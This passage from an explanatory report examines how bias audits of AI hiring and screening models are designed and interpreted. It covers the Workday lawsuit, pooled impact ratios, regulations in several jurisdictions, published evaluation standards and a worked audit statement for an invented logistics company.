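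The method would still be flawed if enforcement improved. The city's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor records from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge them before calculating the ratios. An auditor who merged the pymetrics records would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss all of the failing positions. An employer could then publish a reassuring figure even if its own model was among the worst.

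### The case against Workday

The parties in *Mobley v. Workday*, one of the first American lawsuits over AI in hiring, also dispute whether to combine employers. Mobley, a job applicant, accuses Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, of violating Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination. The EEOC supported him early in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

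In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree, while a federal court in the same California district rejected that reading in 2017. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge again refused in June to dismiss claims against the company.

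The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject these classes and break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Workday also says that the three features at issue came from two companies, were trained on different data, and work only if a customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

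If Workday is right about the configurations, a single impact ratio for all its customers would have the same weakness as the combined figure for pymetrics. Analysing each customer separately is the best way to find a gap at a particular employer, but it also makes a case harder to bring. An applicant who must prove adverse impact at one employer has fewer decisions to analyse and may not be able to afford a lawsuit over one job. A vendor could also use the separate analyses to argue that the applicants have no common claim.

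The court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. But its ruling on the classes will matter to other vendors, because a vendor has far more at stake in a claim by millions of applicants than in a claim by one.

### California, Illinois and the European Union

The California Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Unlike New York City's law, they do not require a bias audit. But if someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that only published a pooled ratio would have a weaker defence than one that had tested its own positions. Illinois has banned the discriminatory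 use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk and places duties on both the companies that supply it and the employers that use it. These duties were originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so the original date may no longer apply. The four-fifths rule is American and has no special standing under the Act, though a company could use the same calculations to look for risks in its own system.

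## What evidence a bias audit should provide

The amount of evidence needed for a claim about a screening model depends on the action it is meant to justify. An employer can open an inquiry after a single complaint, because an inquiry does little harm if the complaint is mistaken. Accusing a vendor of discrimination, or advertising a model as fair, requires far more evidence. The table matches five kinds of evidence to the strongest step each can usually justify.

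| Evidence | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single complaint | Opening an inquiry and preserving the records | Whether race or sex affected the decision |
| An operator's repeated swap test with a clear result | Suspending the model for the position tested | Whether the gap extends to other positions or prompts |
| A correspondence study with enough statistical power | A finding of unequal treatment for the names, prompts and positions tested | How real applicants fare |
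| An outcome audit | A finding of adverse impact | Why the selection rates differ |
| A validity study | A finding about whether the model picks better-qualified applicants | Whether it treats groups alike |

A finding here is an auditor's conclusion. Whether anyone broke the law is for a court to decide.

Some complaints justify more than an inquiry. If an applicant obtains the prompt and it contains an instruction to prefer people under 40, the employer should stop using that prompt immediately, without waiting for statistics. Most complaints are more like the one about the Apple Card, where a customer saw a real difference but could not see its cause.

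An operator can suspend a model on weaker evidence than it would need to accuse the model of discrimination, since it can switch the model back on. The company that swapped the names on 500 past applications got a split of 41 to 29, which was inconclusive. A split of 55 to 15 would have given it good reason to suspend the model for that job while it ran a larger test. But the recruiters who take over during a suspension may discriminate more than the model did.

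No single row of the table is enough to show that a model is fair. The hypothetical model that deducted ten points from women still had equal selection rates, and a model that advanced every second application would pass both a name swap and an outcome audit. Even a model that usually picks the better applicant may do so more reliably among men than among women. An employer who wants to claim that a model is fair therefore needs several kinds of evidence, and should say which groups, positions and dates the claim covers.

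### Nine requirements

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Test the prompt, settings and output format that the employer uses | The auditor clears a configuration that no applicant ever meets |
| Fix the main test before collecting data | The auditor tries several tests and reports the most convenient one |
| State the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect | Readers mistake a small sample for good news |
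| Plant a known disparity and check that the analysis recovers it | A mistake in the analysis hides real gaps |
| Set an equivalence margin in advance for any claim of no bias | A result that isn't significant passes for proof of equal treatment |
| Correct for the number of tests | Chance produces a false accusation |
| Report each position and subgroup separately | Gaps shrink or cancel out in the total |
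| Repeat the audit after each change of model or prompt | The employer relies on results for a system it no longer uses |
| Publish the prompts, names, raw answers and code | Nobody else can find the auditor's mistakes |

The first requirement applies to every step between the application and the decision. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, showed how an auditor can test the wrong step. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social worker's job and put a white, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name on each. Five small models summarised the résumés, and the researchers scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. Every model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other, so an employer could have chosen the top scorer, Llama 2 7B, and called it fair.

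The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. This model chose white candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones when it read Llama 2's summaries. With Gemma 2's, the largest gap was under 2 points. Real recruiters might react differently to the same summaries. Still, an auditor who checked only the quality of the summaries would have had no reason to look for a gap in hiring choices.

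An audit should also test different answer formats. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* also ran its hiring test with models answering through function calls, which are structured replies that other software can act on, and reports that this changed nothing. But the interval for the callback gap ran from −1.2 to +4.2 points, nearly eight times as wide as for ordinary yes-or-no answers. An employer whose software uses function calls shouldn't rely on the yes-or-no result.

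Auditors have many tests to choose from, so it matters that they choose the main one in advance. Zollo and colleagues compared four chatbots by sending them questions designed to provoke offensive remarks about women. They repeated the comparison with seven sets of 1,000 questions, each set written by a different language model. Across the seven sets, Llama 3 8B appeared the most easily provoked, but with the questions written by Mistral 7B it appeared the least. A developer who used only that set would have picked the worst chatbot as the safest. The researchers use the term "d-hacking" for arriving, deliberately or not, at a test that makes a system look fair.

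Before running the main experiment, an auditor can estimate the smallest gap it could detect. In preliminary runs, Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same application varied by about half a point on their five-point scale, but they calculated that their planned experiment could still detect an average difference of 0.1 points.

A bias audit should guard against false alarms, as a method from the staffing industry illustrates. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write résumés for 100 fictitious candidates, each in a neutral version and nine others that varied characteristics such as sex, age and disability. They applied nine measures to each version, and software graded every result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". One of the borderline results was for the neutral version, which had no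 added demographic details. The nine other versions also changed several characteristics at once, so a failing grade would not have shown which detail was responsible. The first, for example, described an older woman who lived far away and spoke English and French.

Publishing a model's raw answers exposes problems that summary figures hide. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the models Gaebler and colleagues tested, gave no usable rating in nearly a quarter of cases. If a model fails more often on one group's applications, leaving out the failures can create or conceal a gap between the groups' ratings.

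### What published standards cover

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. It describes voluntary practices for defining objectives, running tests and reporting results.

In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations objected that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They wanted evaluators in fields such as housing and employment to test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, to keep monitoring systems in use, and to have advice on what to do when they find harm. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had tried out the draft on models that recommend homes to buyers. In that test, people who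 read the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also warned that the test could not be repeated in the same way if a vendor withdrew the model that does the scoring.

Other guidance, not written for bias audits, covers some of the nine requirements. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, represents the work of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, check statistical power and imitate the conditions of real use. But it excludes the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a bias audit measures.

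Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a test's results. In a bias audit, those sources would include the names and the résumés. NIST (2026) sought comments on a further draft in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes that draft as a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests.

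The standards specific to bias cover the whole life of a system. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), the local edition of an international report, describes ways to measure bias from data collection through to use. A specification from ISO/IEC (2024), the international standards bodies, covers setting acceptance criteria at the start and re-evaluating the system later. It applies to machine learning for classification and regression, so it is better suited to a model that produces a score than to one that writes a summary.

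IEEE 7003 (2024), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, includes criteria for choosing test data and guidelines for stating the limits of a system's validated uses. It also addresses users misreading a system's output, for instance by mistaking correlation for causation. An audit of one job position could likewise state the limits of its result, so that readers don't apply it to other jobs.

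Europe's standard on bias is still a draft. The European Commission requested it to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The November 2026 draft contains concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), this includes bias that the provider and the employer consider unwanted under their own specification of the system. An auditor who relies on that specification could overlook a group it omits.

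### A one-page audit statement

An invented logistics company uses a screening model for three positions. Its auditors could publish the following statement.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, prompt and settings in use on 1 October 2026, with yes-or-no answers |
| Applications | 2,000 per position, drawn at random from the past year, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's |
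| Names | 50 for each sex, half associated with Black Americans and half with white Americans, with matching pronouns |
| Main tests | The callback gap in each position, registered before the audit and corrected for three tests |
| Smallest detectable gap | About 1.6 points per position, with 80% power |
| Margin for a claim of similar treatment | 2 points in either direction |
| Planted disparity | An extra 2-point gap against women in a copy of the dispatcher results, which the analysis measured as 2.1 points in total (0.8 to 3.4) |
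| Same name run twice | 4.5% of verdicts changed |
| Not tested | Other names, other protected groups, real applicants' selection rates, and whether the model picks people who do the job well |
| Published | Prompt, names, code and raw answers, with applicants' personal details removed |

Negative gaps in the results mean that women's names did worse.

| Position | Only the man's version advanced | Only the woman's version advanced | Gap (points) | Interval |
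|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 90 | 42 | −2.4 | −3.8 to −1.0 |
| Dispatcher | 46 | 44 | −0.1 | −1.2 to +1.0 |
| Accounts clerk | 40 | 74 | +1.7 | +0.4 to +3.0 |
| All three | 176 | 160 | −0.3 | −0.9 to +0.3 |

The intervals for the single positions are set at 98.3% to allow for three tests, and the last row has an ordinary 95% interval. In the warehouse position, the gap was 2.6 points among Black names and 2.2 among white names, so the result did not come from one racial group alone.

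The statement's conclusion may truthfully read: "In the configuration tested, women's names lowered the chance of advancing by about 2.4 percentage points for warehouse supervisor and raised it by about 1.7 points for accounts clerk. Any effect for dispatcher was smaller than 2 points."

Publishing only the last row, which easily meets the 2-point margin, would be misleading because nobody applies to all three positions at once. This would be true even if the company accurately reported that "an independent audit found a gap of just 0.3 points between men and women." The company also can't say that the model is free of bias, even for dispatchers, since the auditors tested only sex and only through names and pronouns.

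### How small a gap matters

The dispatcher result passes with a margin of 2 points and would fail with a margin of 1. Statistics can't determine which margin is right. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's public equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges.

People who favour a generous margin point out that an auditor who tests enough applications will find some gap in almost any model, and that employers can't retrain or replace a model over every gap of a tenth of a point. The four-fifths rule also allows some gap, and the 2.4-point gap for warehouse supervisor would easily pass it.

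Those who want a strict margin reply that Title VII sets no minimum amount by which race or sex may affect a decision. Small gaps can also affect many people when a model is widely used. With a 2.4-point gap, a firm that receives 50 applications a year from women would advance about one fewer woman, while a vendor's model that screens 500,000 women would reject an extra 12,000.

The best margin therefore depends on how many people the model is used to assess, so a vendor should have to meet a stricter one than a small employer. Auditors should state the margin in people as well as percentage points. Yashwant and colleagues propose reporting results against a strict threshold for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. Labelling the two clearly is honest, but the executives who decide whether to keep the model need the strict result at least as much as researchers do.

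### Gaps that favour a disadvantaged group

Women did better than men for the accounts clerk position. Some people would not count this as a failure, because women have faced more discrimination in hiring and a small advantage might offset a disadvantage elsewhere in the process. Others argue that the law protects each applicant, and that when the number of interviews is fixed, giving one person an unearned advantage means someone else loses a place.

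Yashwant and colleagues define bias as disadvantaging a group rather than favoring one. They also include clearly unqualified candidates in their tests, because a model could otherwise pass by raising the scores of everyone with a particular characteristic. But when a shortlist has a fixed number of places, favoring one group disadvantages another, so the definition doesn't settle the dispute.

An auditor should test for gaps in both directions by the same standard and report both. The 1.7-point gap is evidence of unequal treatment, regardless of the history behind it. It also doesn't compensate anyone, because the women who gained as accounts clerks are different people from those who lost as warehouse supervisors. An employer that wants to correct a historical disadvantage should do so openly and within the law instead of relying on unexplained bias in a model.

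### False accusations and missed discrimination

A false accusation can drive away a vendor's customers and make later, accurate accusations less credible. Discrimination that an audit misses harms applicants, who usually can't detect it themselves. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false accusations but increases the chance of missing real discrimination.

Suppose a regulator audits 1,000 models, of which 200 have a gap and 800 do not. Each audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. The table compares the usual 5% threshold with a 1% threshold, and with a procedure that audits every flagged model again on fresh applications.

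| Procedure | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, 5% threshold | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| One audit, 1% threshold | 118 | 8 | 82 |
| Two audits, 5% threshold each time | 128 | 2 | 72 |

Repeating the audit is better than tightening the threshold, since it finds more of the biased models and flags fewer unbiased ones. It requires only 200 extra audits. The regulator could use the first result to demand records and wait for the second before naming a vendor. But a second audit won't correct a design flaw if the auditors use the same method both times.

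### Access, payment and independence

Some researchers and regulators may have to test a model without the vendor's records or access to its internal workings. Such a test can be enough to show unequal treatment, because a model that changes its decision when only the person's name changes is treating people unequally, whatever the mechanism. Outside testers also don't need the vendor's permission to publish their results. Vendors can fairly reply that the test may have used a prompt no customer uses.

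An outside test is much weaker evidence in a model's favour than against it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that correspondence studies of employers can't show how the decision was made, and that audits of an algorithm outside its real setting can't show its effects on applicants. To conclude that a system doesn't discriminate, an auditor needs the real prompt and the outcomes by position. An auditor can measure a gap without access to the model's activations, though that access can help explain it.

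The vendor or employer usually has the data and profits from the system, so there is good reason to make it pay for the audit. But an auditor who wants more work from the same client has a reason to choose a lenient test. Public funding would remove that incentive, though it would shift the cost to taxpayers and might pay for far fewer audits.

Two studies of pymetrics show how much the scope of an audit matters. The earlier one, which the company funded, examined seven of its models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues later examined what happened to applicants and found adverse impact in some positions. These findings are compatible because the earlier study checked only how the company built a few models. But a customer who had read only that study could have judged pymetrics far too favourably.

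A vendor can pay for an audit without controlling the result if someone else chooses the auditor, the auditor registers the main test, and the contract gives the vendor no veto. The agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto, but it included confidentiality terms for company information, and the researchers' access to the data ended in December 2025. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis would need a new agreement.

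### Choosing the next test from logs and complaints

Operators can use their own records to decide what to test next. For each application, the log should contain the model version, the prompt, the settings, the full answer and any change a recruiter made to the verdict. Without these, nobody can rerun a disputed decision under the original conditions. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), another draft European standard, covers logging.

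Suppose several women complain to the logistics company that the model rejected them for warehouse supervisor jobs after they had taken career breaks. The auditors look at the 90 pairs in which only the man's version advanced and notice that many of the résumés contain a gap. This is a reason to run a new test, but it isn't yet a finding, because a search through many features can turn up a pattern by chance.

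The company could then take 2,000 new applications and submit each in four versions, under a man's or a woman's name and with or without a one-year gap. If the gap lowers the men's rate from 42% to 38% and the women's from 41% to 33%, the penalty is 4 points for men and 8 for women. The company can then test whether chance explains the extra 4-point penalty for women.

Logs can also show when to repeat an audit. The operator keeps 500 old applications and runs them again after every update. With the original system, about 22 verdicts would change between runs by chance. If 60 change, the system itself is different, even if the vendor has announced nothing. The rerun doesn't show whether the change affects one group more than another, so the operator has to repeat the name swaps.

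The company can't rely only on complaints to decide which positions to test. The men who lost interviews for the accounts clerk position may never suspect that their sex mattered, and applicants with little time or money may not complain at all. The company should also test some positions chosen at random.
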